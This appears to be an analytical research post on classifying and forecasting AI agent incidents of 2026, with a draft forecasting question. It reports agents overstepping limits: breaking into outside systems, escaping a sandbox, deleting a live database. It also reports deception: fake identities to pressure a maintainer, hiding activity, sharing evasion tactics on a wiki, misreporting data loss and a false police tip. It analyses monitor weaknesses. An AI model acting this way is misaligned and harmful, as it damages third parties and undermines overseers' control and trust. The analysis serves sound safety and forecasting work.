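The research model deserves the mildest grade. When it couldn't reach its own target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, but concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised that the system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise. "Mistaken" is a generous reading, since the replica theory was far-fetched and the replays suggest that the model stopped partly by luck.

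Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this case in as much depth as the other three. If an agent tries to stop but the operator has given it no way to, more of the fault lies with the operator, although the agent could still have taken no further action.

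The company earlier blamed mainly operational failure. By 31 August it blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

### An open path can still lead to an escape

Anthropic says that Claude never deliberately tried to escape in these incidents and that it went online through an open path. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* still counts them as escapes. The headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) suggests that the model forced its way out.

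"Escape" is a defensible term here, but "broke out" is wrong. Anthropic meant these tests to be sealed and Claude acted outside them, which is enough to count as an escape whether the agent defeated the containment or found it already open.

AISI's case was not an escape, because AISI had allowed its agents onto the internet to download tools, and none tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems. Yet one of them invented people to deceive a stranger, behaving at least as badly as any of Anthropic's. A forecasting question about escapes would therefore leave out that agent, even though it would include the research model that stopped itself.

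### The false identities in AISI's test

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI's agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Most were part of one agent's long effort to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

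The agent seems to have been both mistaken and reckless. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, it appeared to believe, wrongly, that the project was connected to its task. But after seeing how Mythos 5 behaved in the simulated versions, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the victims as simulated. When one event involves several kinds of fault, a resolver should probably use the most serious grade the evidence supports.

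AISI was negligent too, by its own account. The table compares its tests and Anthropic's with precautions that Anthropic recommended in August.

| Precaution | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Block the internet unless the test needs it | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Tell the agent what is out of bounds | No limits on where to search | No specific ban on using the internet against people |
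| Check that the agent can solve the task as intended | Some agents could not reach their targets | In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it had to exceed its limits |
| Watch each run as it happens | Mostly checked samples afterwards | Relied on general security monitoring |

It would be unfair to judge operators in July by standards written in August. AISI says open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in such tests. But OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. AISI's agents began their unauthorised actions on 25 July. AISI could not have known what Anthropic was about to disclose, but OpenAI's announcement was a good reason to reconsider those practices. AISI admits it had not revisited its judgement about internet access quickly enough as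 models became more capable.

The faulty prompt is the best excuse for the agent's behavior, but only a partial one, because in some runs the agent did the same thing even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

It is somewhat unclear what the agents had been told. AISI says it had not specifically instructed them to avoid using the open internet in this way. But according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, OpenAI said its model's two actions involved using the internet in ways the prompt prohibited. Both statements could be true if the prompt banned some uses and didn't mention others. A resolver would need to see the prompt to decide whether the agent broke an explicit rule or ignored an obvious but unstated one.

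This is probably the clearest close call among the cases outside OpenAI. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Under aviation's test, it matters whether the maintainer's review was a reliable defence or worked only by luck. Software projects routinely review code from strangers, which suggests the review was reliable. But the agent was trying to corrupt it by inventing a second reviewer, and a busier maintainer might have been fooled. The severity of the potential harm depends on how many people use the project.

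In October, AISI (2026) distinguished faults in the test environment from faults in the model's conduct. It wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and it investigated the model's conduct as a further cause.

### OpenAI's wiki and its public post

In another OpenAI case, agents took over DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that the agents were working on a web research test in which their web access was supposedly controlled. They discovered they could edit public wikis and spent weeks using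 them to collaborate.

The agents shared tactics for getting around restrictions and avoiding detection, which suggests that at least some of them knew they were breaking rules. If OpenAI meant them only to read the web, it was negligent, because its controls let them write to it for weeks. Still, the incident itself was not much of a close call, because the agents defaced an almost abandoned website and nobody has described how that would be likely to lead to severe harm. The tactics they shared are better described as a hazard, because other agents could have used them somewhere more important.

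Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet about the episode for weeks. The company explained that the misalignment was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded that such incidents needed more openness.

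OpenAI's silence after the event is a separate fault from letting it happen. The silence matters to forecasters because a question that closed in August would not have counted the event. But it doesn't make OpenAI complicit in the edits or mean that the agents came any closer to causing a disaster.

The case in which the operator came closest to being careful also comes from OpenAI. An internal model built to work for long periods had an explicit instruction to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post the results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

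The model broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and violated a clear rule. Its effort to get out makes an accident unlikely, but it may have lost track of the rule during a long session, as Mythos 5 seemed to do only a few steps after a reminder. According to IST, OpenAI's 20 July disclosure also mentioned earlier models that gave up when they met a sandbox obstacle. If the sandbox was equally weak for those models, the new model got out because it was more persistent. But a weakness that OpenAI could have found earlier would also count against OpenAI, so the classification is arguable.

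This is an escape by any definition, but it was hardly a close call, because all the model did after escaping was publish its work. Forecasters should count it if they want to predict whether developers can contain their agents, but could reasonably leave it out if they want to predict danger.

Two other companies disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* mentions that Meta reported an AI hacking an outside company and that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reported a sandbox escape. Such short descriptions can show that something happened, but not who was at fault. To classify the Meta case, a resolver would need to know what the agent had been told and whether it recognised that the company was real. For the Moonshot case, the resolver would also need to know what the agent did after it escaped.

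### Cases from ordinary work

Most incidents so far began in hacking tests, where developers ask agents to attack something. Agents have also done things they weren't allowed to do during everyday tasks, usually with smaller consequences.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. The agent deleted a live database of business contacts after Lemkin had told it to make no changes. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. "Knowing" is the natural grade because the agent acted against a clear instruction. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of it comes from the agent's own explanations afterwards.

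The Replit case also shows that "the operator" can be hard to identify. Lemkin was running the agent and had given it a sensible instruction. Replit had built its service so that the agent could reach live data during development, and separated development from live data only after the incident. The operator was therefore fairly careful if we count Lemkin as the operator, but negligent if we count Replit. Counting Replit seems better, since only Replit could have put the missing barrier in place, but a forecasting question should state whose precautions count.

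A similar-looking case from the same month involved no misalignment. A user asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder, did not detect the failure, and destroyed most of the files by trying to move them there. It had permission to move the files and was trying to do what the user wanted. This was a malfunction, and it should not count as a close call with a misaligned AI, however valuable the files were.

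Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. The models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than those it had reported earlier. It attributes most of the newly reported cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

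In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms.

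It seems fairer to call the model reckless than mistaken about its limits. Nobody had forbidden the exact act, but the page was plainly about a real murder, and an agent shouldn't need a specific rule against inventing evidence for the police. Anthropic was negligent in letting a model submit forms on random live websites, and it was slow to notice. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later.

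The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. If it had got through, detectives would probably have wasted some time. A false witness can help convict an innocent person, but this tip named nobody, and many people would have had to believe it before it could lead to a conviction. It is a good example of an event that sounds alarming but is not close to severe harm.

In September, Anthropic wrote that the behaviour in its hacking incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases were much milder, so they don't refute that. But they show the same habit of pushing past an obstacle in tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. That habit could matter more when an ordinary task involves something dangerous.

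### When a person wants the attack

The right-hand column of the grid is for misuse. It includes the 2025 hacking campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did most of the work in attacking about 30 organisations, but people chose the targets and told Claude it was helping a security company with defensive testing.

Claude's behaviour here looks rather like its behaviour in Anthropic's own tests, since in both cases it attacked real organisations after people had misled it about the situation. The difference is that the hackers wanted real organisations to be attacked and Anthropic's testers did not. A resolver therefore can't identify misuse from an agent's actions alone, and should wait to decide until they know who was running it.

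A definition of misalignment can also accidentally include misuse. If an AI is misaligned whenever it pursues something that its developer *or* its user did not want, the hacking campaign qualifies, because Anthropic did not want it. A question about misaligned AI should exclude harm the operator asked for. It should also cover cases where the operator asks for one crime and the agent commits a much larger one. If the hackers had told Claude to steal emails and it had shut down a hospital to get them, the shutdown would be a better candidate for misalignment than the theft.

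### How outside bodies classified the same events

IST rated the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents together at Level 2 on its six-level scale for loss of control. Its two main reasons were that the incidents had moved from a test environment to a production environment and that they all showed the same warning sign, the unauthorised acquisition of resources. It considered AISI's case the most concerning because several warning signs appeared together.

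The first reason confuses two meanings of "production". The agents reached other organisations' production systems, meaning systems in live use. But the agents were in tests, so IST overstates the facts when it says that the behaviour appeared "in deployment". The rating can still stand despite this mistake, since Level 2 also covers several research findings that point to the same sign.

If these count as real-world incidents, though, Level 2 looks too low. Level 3 requires several real-world incidents with a consistent pattern, and IST found that in all the cases the agents were focused on completing a task, some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time and there was a route to the internet. IST published its rating on 6 August, before it could have known about the wiki or Anthropic's fourth incident, both of which strengthen the case for a pattern. The rating is best read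 as "at least Level 2".

The OECD's automated monitor sorts news stories into incidents and hazards, and uses AI to write its reasons. In *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, it labelled Anthropic's cases an incident. The stated reason was that the models' "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)" had directly caused unauthorised access and harm to property. The label fits the OECD's definition because the harm happened, but the reason is wrong, or at least incomplete. People had misconfigured the test environment, and the models were working well enough to break into several organisations. Calling this a malfunction of the models hides Anthropic's negligence and the models' recklessness.

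The monitor did worse with the German wiki, for which it created at least three entries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the event to spring 2024 and attributes the harm to the AI's "use". OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives a start date of May 2023 and attributes the harm to "use and malfunction". OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the event with the Hugging Face intrusion and attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse". The agents actually began posting in May 2026, and nobody has suggested that a person misused them.

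All three entries treat the takeover as harm that had already occurred, which is correct on a literal reading because the agents damaged somebody else's website. One entry exaggerates when it says they disrupted "a virtual community", since the site had only about two edits a year. The wording about fault is no use to a resolver because it differs between entries that describe the same facts.

Another entry, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), describes agents breaching outside companies but also says that "no agents left OpenAI's network". These statements seem to conflict, but the second may be a clumsy way of saying that the agents ran on OpenAI's computers while acting on other companies' systems. A resolver who relied on that sentence alone could wrongly decide that no escape occurred.

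The monitor also has an entry for a management decision. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) concerns the closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks. The closure could be a hazard under the OECD's broad definition if weaker oversight might plausibly lead to harm, but it could not be a close call because no AI did anything.

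Even a perfectly accurate monitor would rank these events oddly if it followed the OECD's definitions. The wiki takeover is an incident because it did some damage, but the attempt to plant malicious code in a public software project would probably be only a hazard because a maintainer rejected the code.

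## How incident counts become forecasts

A forecaster estimating how likely a close call is next year might start by counting past ones. The OECD monitor's three entries for one German wiki show how a raw count can mislead. Even a careful count leaves out how many opportunities there were for an incident and how many incidents nobody has found or reported.

### Two rates that differ by a factor of 1,900

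In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking evaluations and found six in which Claude had got into another organisation's systems, or about 4 in 100,000. AISI found unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, although Mythos 5 was involved in both sets of incidents.

| | Anthropic | AISI |
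|---|---|---|
| Affected runs | 6 of 141,006 | 10 of 122 |
| Task | Many different hacking evaluations | One hacking challenge on two simulated networks |
| Internet access | Possible, and open by mistake in an unknown number of runs | Open on purpose in every run |
| What counts | Getting into an outside organisation's live systems | Any out-of-bounds action aimed at outsiders, successful or not |
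| Method of review | Search by AI agents | Automated scans and expert reading |

Internet access probably explains most of the gap. Anthropic's rate combines how often a test had a way out with how often Claude misused it, while AISI's rate measures only misuse, because every run had a way out. If Claude misused an open connection 8% of the time, about 73 runs with an open connection, out of 141,006, would account for Anthropic's six affected runs.

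The definitions also differ. AISI counted attempts, and says the most serious ones failed, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins to an organisation's live systems. Under Anthropic's definition, AISI's figure might have been zero. Nobody has published the number of failed attempts in Anthropic's runs.

Neither figure is precise. Ten affected runs out of AISI's 122 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15% even if the runs had been independent, which they weren't. It is also unclear what to count. AISI's case could be counted as ten affected runs, as 19 actions, or as one incident, since most of it was a single agent's campaign. Anthropic reported three incidents from six runs because four of the runs hit the same company.

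While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, including a seventh affected run. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Seven affected runs in 481 million transcripts is about 1.5 in 100 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the July rate. The rate fell because Anthropic had added many transcripts in which an attack on strangers was never likely, not because Claude had become safer.

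Turning any of these rates into a forecast means multiplying it by the number of similar future runs. But both organisations have since tightened their controls on tests, so there may be few similar runs. Anthropic's rate of six affected runs in 141,006 is therefore a poor guide to how many of its next 141,006 runs will be affected.

### What the databases count

Public catalogues of incidents have no denominator, and their totals depend heavily on where their compilers look and what they are willing to include.

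The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that this favours stories that are novel or emotional, or that involve measurable harm such as a death, and is likely to leave out technical incidents. It adds that a report can take from days to months to enter a database. A close call usually has no victim and is often technical, so these databases are especially likely to miss it.

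News coverage can also inflate or deflate the count. The monitor gave the takeover of the German wiki at least three entries, but it put nearly 700 cases of misbehaving chatbots and agents into a single entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), because journalists had covered them as one study. Another entry, OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), groups several articles about a laboratory experiment that harmed nobody and labels the experiment a hazard. Forecasting the number of entries for next year would therefore mostly mean forecasting what journalists write about.

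Those 700 or so cases came from Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. They searched the social network X, rather than the news, for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, which means many of their cases do not fully meet that definition.

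Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI with a suspicious behaviour or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap AI model discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Removing duplicates and experiments left 698 incidents.

| Minimum score | Incidents |
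|---|---|
| 5 | 698 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

Almost three-quarters of the incidents scored 5. A score of 5 means that a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than a mundane one, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. In the one incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to a widely used software project and, when a volunteer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him.

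Many of the posts contain screenshots, which people can fake, and the researchers did not check every story with the person who posted it. They told the scoring model to be conservative, and on a sample of 52 posts its scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a small error rate. If the model wrongly accepted just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 reports, or some 40%, would be false.

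The count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Growing discussion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the increase doesn't show that each agent became more likely to misbehave, since more people were using agents, and users may have become better at documenting what went wrong. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities.

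The count is a poor measure of close calls, because a strict reading of the rule against experiments would exclude the most serious events of 2026, which began in tests. The remaining incidents are mostly deleted files, false claims of finished work and ignored instructions. Most of the harm was minor or easy to undo.

METR's catalogue of 44 incidents is smaller and more selective. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection, but in none did it effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs. The absence of such cases is only partly reassuring, because an agent that successfully erased the evidence would probably not appear in the catalogue.

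### From a rate to a probability

Suppose a forecaster has settled on a rate for some kind of close call. A question about it resolves Yes only if an event happens, somebody detects it and the news becomes public in time. A simple model combines these:

**P(yes) = 1 − exp(−rate × detection × disclosure × years)**

The rate is the expected number of events per year. Detection is the share of events that somebody notices, and disclosure is the share of those that become public before the deadline. The product of the rate, detection, disclosure and the forecast period in years is N, the expected number of events that become public. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability that none become public is exp(−N).

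For example, suppose four events happen a year, people detect half of them, and half of the detected ones become public before the deadline. We should expect two events over six months, but only 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 public ones. The probability that at least one event happens is 86%, but the probability of a Yes is only 39%.

Very different situations can produce the same forecast:

| Events per year | Detected | Disclosed in time | Chance of an event in six months | Chance of a Yes |
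|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 86% | 39% |
| 16 | 25% | 25% | Over 99.9% | 39% |

Two forecasters could therefore agree on 39% even if one believes close calls are sixteen times as common as the other does. Learning the question's answer would not help settle their disagreement. It would help to ask them separately for the rate of close calls and the chance that one becomes public.

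The model probably overstates the chance of a Yes when disclosures come in batches. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so one company's announcement led to the disclosure of another's incidents. Suppose we expect an average of 0.5 public events in six months, but they always arrive four at a time. Then we should expect 0.125 batches, and the chance of a Yes falls from 39% to 12%.

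Uncertainty about the rate has a smaller effect here. If the true rate is equally likely to be one or seven events a year, the average is still four, but the chance of a Yes is 35%. Raising the rate adds less and less to the chance of a Yes, so the high rate doesn't fully make up for the low one.

### How long events stay hidden

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long disclosure takes:

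| Event | When it happened | When the operator found it | When the operator disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | September |
| The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| AISI's agents act against outsiders | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

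These operators usually disclosed incidents within days or weeks of finding them. The long delays came before discovery. OpenAI and AISI found their incidents quickly because an alarm went off, whereas Anthropic found its incidents only when it went looking. The victims were little help in detecting incidents, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

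A forecasting question might have asked whether an AI agent would break into an outside organisation's systems without authorisation in the first half of 2026. A resolver who checked on 1 July would have found no public report of Anthropic's January and April incidents, or of the May attacks that Google confirmed in September. Unless other cases had been public by then, the resolver would have answered No when the correct answer was Yes.

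The effect of a reporting delay depends on how the question is worded. Suppose again that there are four events a year, and that each becomes public exactly three months after it happens. If an event must both happen and become public within the same six months, only events in the first three months can count, and the chance of a Yes is 63%. If only the report must appear in those six months, events from the previous three months count too, and the chance is 86%.

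Reporting delays also make recent months look safer than they were. If 40% of events usually become public within three months, ten known events from the last quarter suggest a final count of about 25. But forecasters can't estimate that 40% very well, because they can measure the delay only for events that eventually became public, which leaves out any that stay hidden.

A large search can reduce this problem. In its wider review, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude read the 9.2 million selected by the scan more closely. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. A search that missed half of all serious incidents would have had only a one-in-16 chance of finding all four, assuming they were equally hard to spot.

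These incidents may not have been typical, because Anthropic had originally found them with AI. Both searches could miss an incident that AI reviewers tend to misread. Anthropic's tests of new monitors that read a model's reasoning showed that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

### How much silence is worth

A lack of incidents can also be evidence about risk. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report in March, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It said its confidence came partly from the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

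That was a reasonable argument, but an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems two months earlier, and nobody knew. The break-in happened in a test, so METR's statement about public use was still true. But a reader would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of reports that the model had never done this.

As with official reports, a lack of public reports is weaker evidence that nothing happened when few events become public. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a certain kind of close call happens four times a year on average or never happens. After six months without a report, the probability that it happens four times a year should fall from 50% to 12% if every event becomes public. If only a quarter do, it should fall to 38%.

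There is good reason to doubt that companies detect every incident. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported previously unknown weaknesses in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its own agents up to 21 July 2026, though they did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was already making. Few recorded incidents at OpenAI in the first half of 2026 would therefore have been weak evidence that its agents were behaving well.

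### Estimating behaviour too rare to see in a test

Developers want to know how often a model will misbehave before it has done so, but a small test can't measure this directly. Five of the models in AISI's exercise did nothing wrong in a combined 44 runs. Even a model that misbehaved 6% of the time would have about a 7% chance of getting through 44 runs without misbehaving. As a rule of thumb, if nothing happens in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*.

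Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more out of a small test. They measured how likely each prompt was to produce the bad behaviour, even if that was only once in thousands of attempts, and looked at how this probability grew among the riskiest prompts. If p is the probability for the riskiest prompt in every n, then for large n:

**ln(1/p) ≈ C ÷ n^k**

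C and k are constants estimated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 1,000. The left-hand side then falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. If it drops by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, twenty times as often as any prompt in the test.

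Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying out its weights, while varying the instructions that described its job and personality. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

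These are good results for such small samples, but choosing "copy my weights" from two options is very different from actually copying them. The method also assumes that the prompts people use later will resemble those in the test.

Later researchers have found ways to measure rare behaviour with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a less safe version of a model, collect its harmful answers and correct for how much less likely the original is to give them. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give it, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples. But they also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate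 estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for another.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly bad result, 10% of those produce a worse one, and so on for four steps, the worst result has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Their method needs as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internals. They have applied it only to models that produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They warn that, because the prompts are artificial, the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

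OpenAI starts from real use instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take old conversations with identifying details removed and have a new model write the next reply. This makes the test more realistic, but according to the news site AlgeriaTech, it can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that rate could occur almost 5,000 times a day on a service that handles a billion messages daily, without the test having revealed it.

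All these methods work best when a model's behaviour shows up in a short answer. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so 10,000 of them would take at least 100,000 hours. Extrapolation also doesn't help if the test leaves out the situation that causes the trouble. Anthropic says that, before its incidents, it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

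Incidents are even harder to forecast when agents influence one another. Once agents can recruit each other, multiplying the number of agents by the rate at which a lone agent attacks no longer gives the number of attackers. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face through a shared message board, and forecasters could not have predicted this from how often a lone agent attacks an outside company, even if they had measured that rate precisely.

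## A draft question tested against the cases

A definition can look clear until somebody applies it to a real event. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then checks how they sort ten cases. The cases that were hard to classify are a useful guide for anyone writing a forecasting question.

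### A test of eight criteria

The researchers drew up 27 possible criteria from AI laws and from fields such as public health and finance, and kept eight. An assessor works through them in order. The first two are whether AI helped cause the incident and whether an exclusion applies, such as one for military use. Under the third, the assessor immediately escalates three kinds of event, even if nobody has been harmed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the exfiltration of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. The other five cover links with earlier incidents, severity, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

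Five of the ten cases were classified as "escalate", including the Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude. Two were classified as "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help, and three as "discard". One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. Another concerned military targeting. In the third, OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the researchers judged that AI had not helped to cause the attack. The ricin plot seems the most likely of the three to have been wrongly discarded, because evidence that AI helped could still emerge and would trigger immediate escalation.

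The criteria came close to missing two more cases. Thousands of people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, and hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users were showing signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single image or conversation was severe enough to escalate, so the researchers had to assess each set of events as a group. Even then, neither case reached the required level of four out of five in any category of harm, because the scale had no good way to measure distress or loss of dignity. The paper still reports both as escalated, so the researchers seem to have supplemented the scores with their own judgement.

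Only one of the ten cases involved an agent acting on its own against somebody's interests. That coding agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its work, and the case got only an alert. Gomez and colleagues left intention out of the criteria because assessors can rarely establish it early on and don't need it to decide on a response. They point out that countries must report certain disease outbreaks whether or not somebody caused them deliberately. That makes sense in an emergency, but a forecast about misaligned AI has a different purpose, and its resolver may have months to examine the logs.

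The test is better at finding weak points than at measuring how often criteria fail. It covers only ten cases, and the same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results. The team acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

### The wording

The draft below is a new proposal, and no forecasting platform has adopted it. It consists of three yes-or-no questions about 2027:

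- **Boundary breach:** Will an AI agent go beyond its limits in a way that meets clauses 1 to 4?
- **Close call:** Will such a breach cause severe harm or come close to causing it?
- **Harmful incident:** Will such a breach cause severe harm?

The same nine clauses apply to all three questions:

1. **Agent.** An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools, without a person approving each step. It counts whether or not its developer has released it.
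2. **Boundary.** The agent acted on a computer system, a physical device or a person in a way that its operator or user had not authorised. No written ban is necessary if a competent person with the same instructions would have known that the act was off limits. Being able to do something is not permission to do it.
3. **Knowledge.** The agent recognised that it was going beyond its limits, or carried on despite clear signs that it was. Its logs, its attempts at concealment or repeated replays of the event can show this. Its own explanation afterwards is not enough.
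4. **Request.** Nobody asked for the act or staged the situation to provoke it. An instruction from another AI is not a request. An act that stays inside a test does not count, but one that begins in a test counts if it reaches people or systems outside.
5. **Severity.** Severe harm means a death or life-threatening injury; direct losses of at least $100 million, ignoring share prices; or at least 10,000 people losing power, water or emergency care for 24 hours.
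6. **Barriers.** An event came close to severe harm if such harm was the most credible result of its going further, using only abilities that the agent had already shown, and fewer than two working barriers stood in the way. Ignore barriers that had already failed. Count barriers as one if the same skill or mistake would defeat them. Luck and the agent's own decision to stop are not barriers.
7. **Sources.** The evidence must come from the operator, the developer, an affected organisation, a court, a government body or outside investigators who saw the logs. A news report counts only if it quotes such evidence.
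8. **Dates.** The agent must have acted in 2027, in Coordinated Universal Time. The evidence must be public by 30 September 2028. If it is not, the question resolves No.
9. **Counting.** Acts within 30 days of each other are one event if the agents communicated, shared access or were doing the same task for the same operator. The resolver adds up the harm from all of them.

The close-call question includes events that did cause severe harm. Otherwise the same event would count if a pharmacist caught it in time, but not if the pharmacist was away and severe harm followed. Forecasters can also use this rule to check their answers, because the probability of severe harm can't be higher than the probability of a close call.

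The question counts only severe harmful incidents because a single stolen password is also a harm, and people would learn very little from a question that counted every one.

Clause 1 includes unreleased models because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model in that attack as an internal prototype "not intended for release". Clause 1 sets no capability threshold, since clause 6 requires that the agent had already shown the abilities it would have needed.

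Clause 3 accepts several kinds of evidence because investigators rarely find a plain admission. Wijk and colleagues quote an agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face and called the activity malicious. The refusal doesn't prove what the other agents recognised, but it suggests the warning signs were visible.

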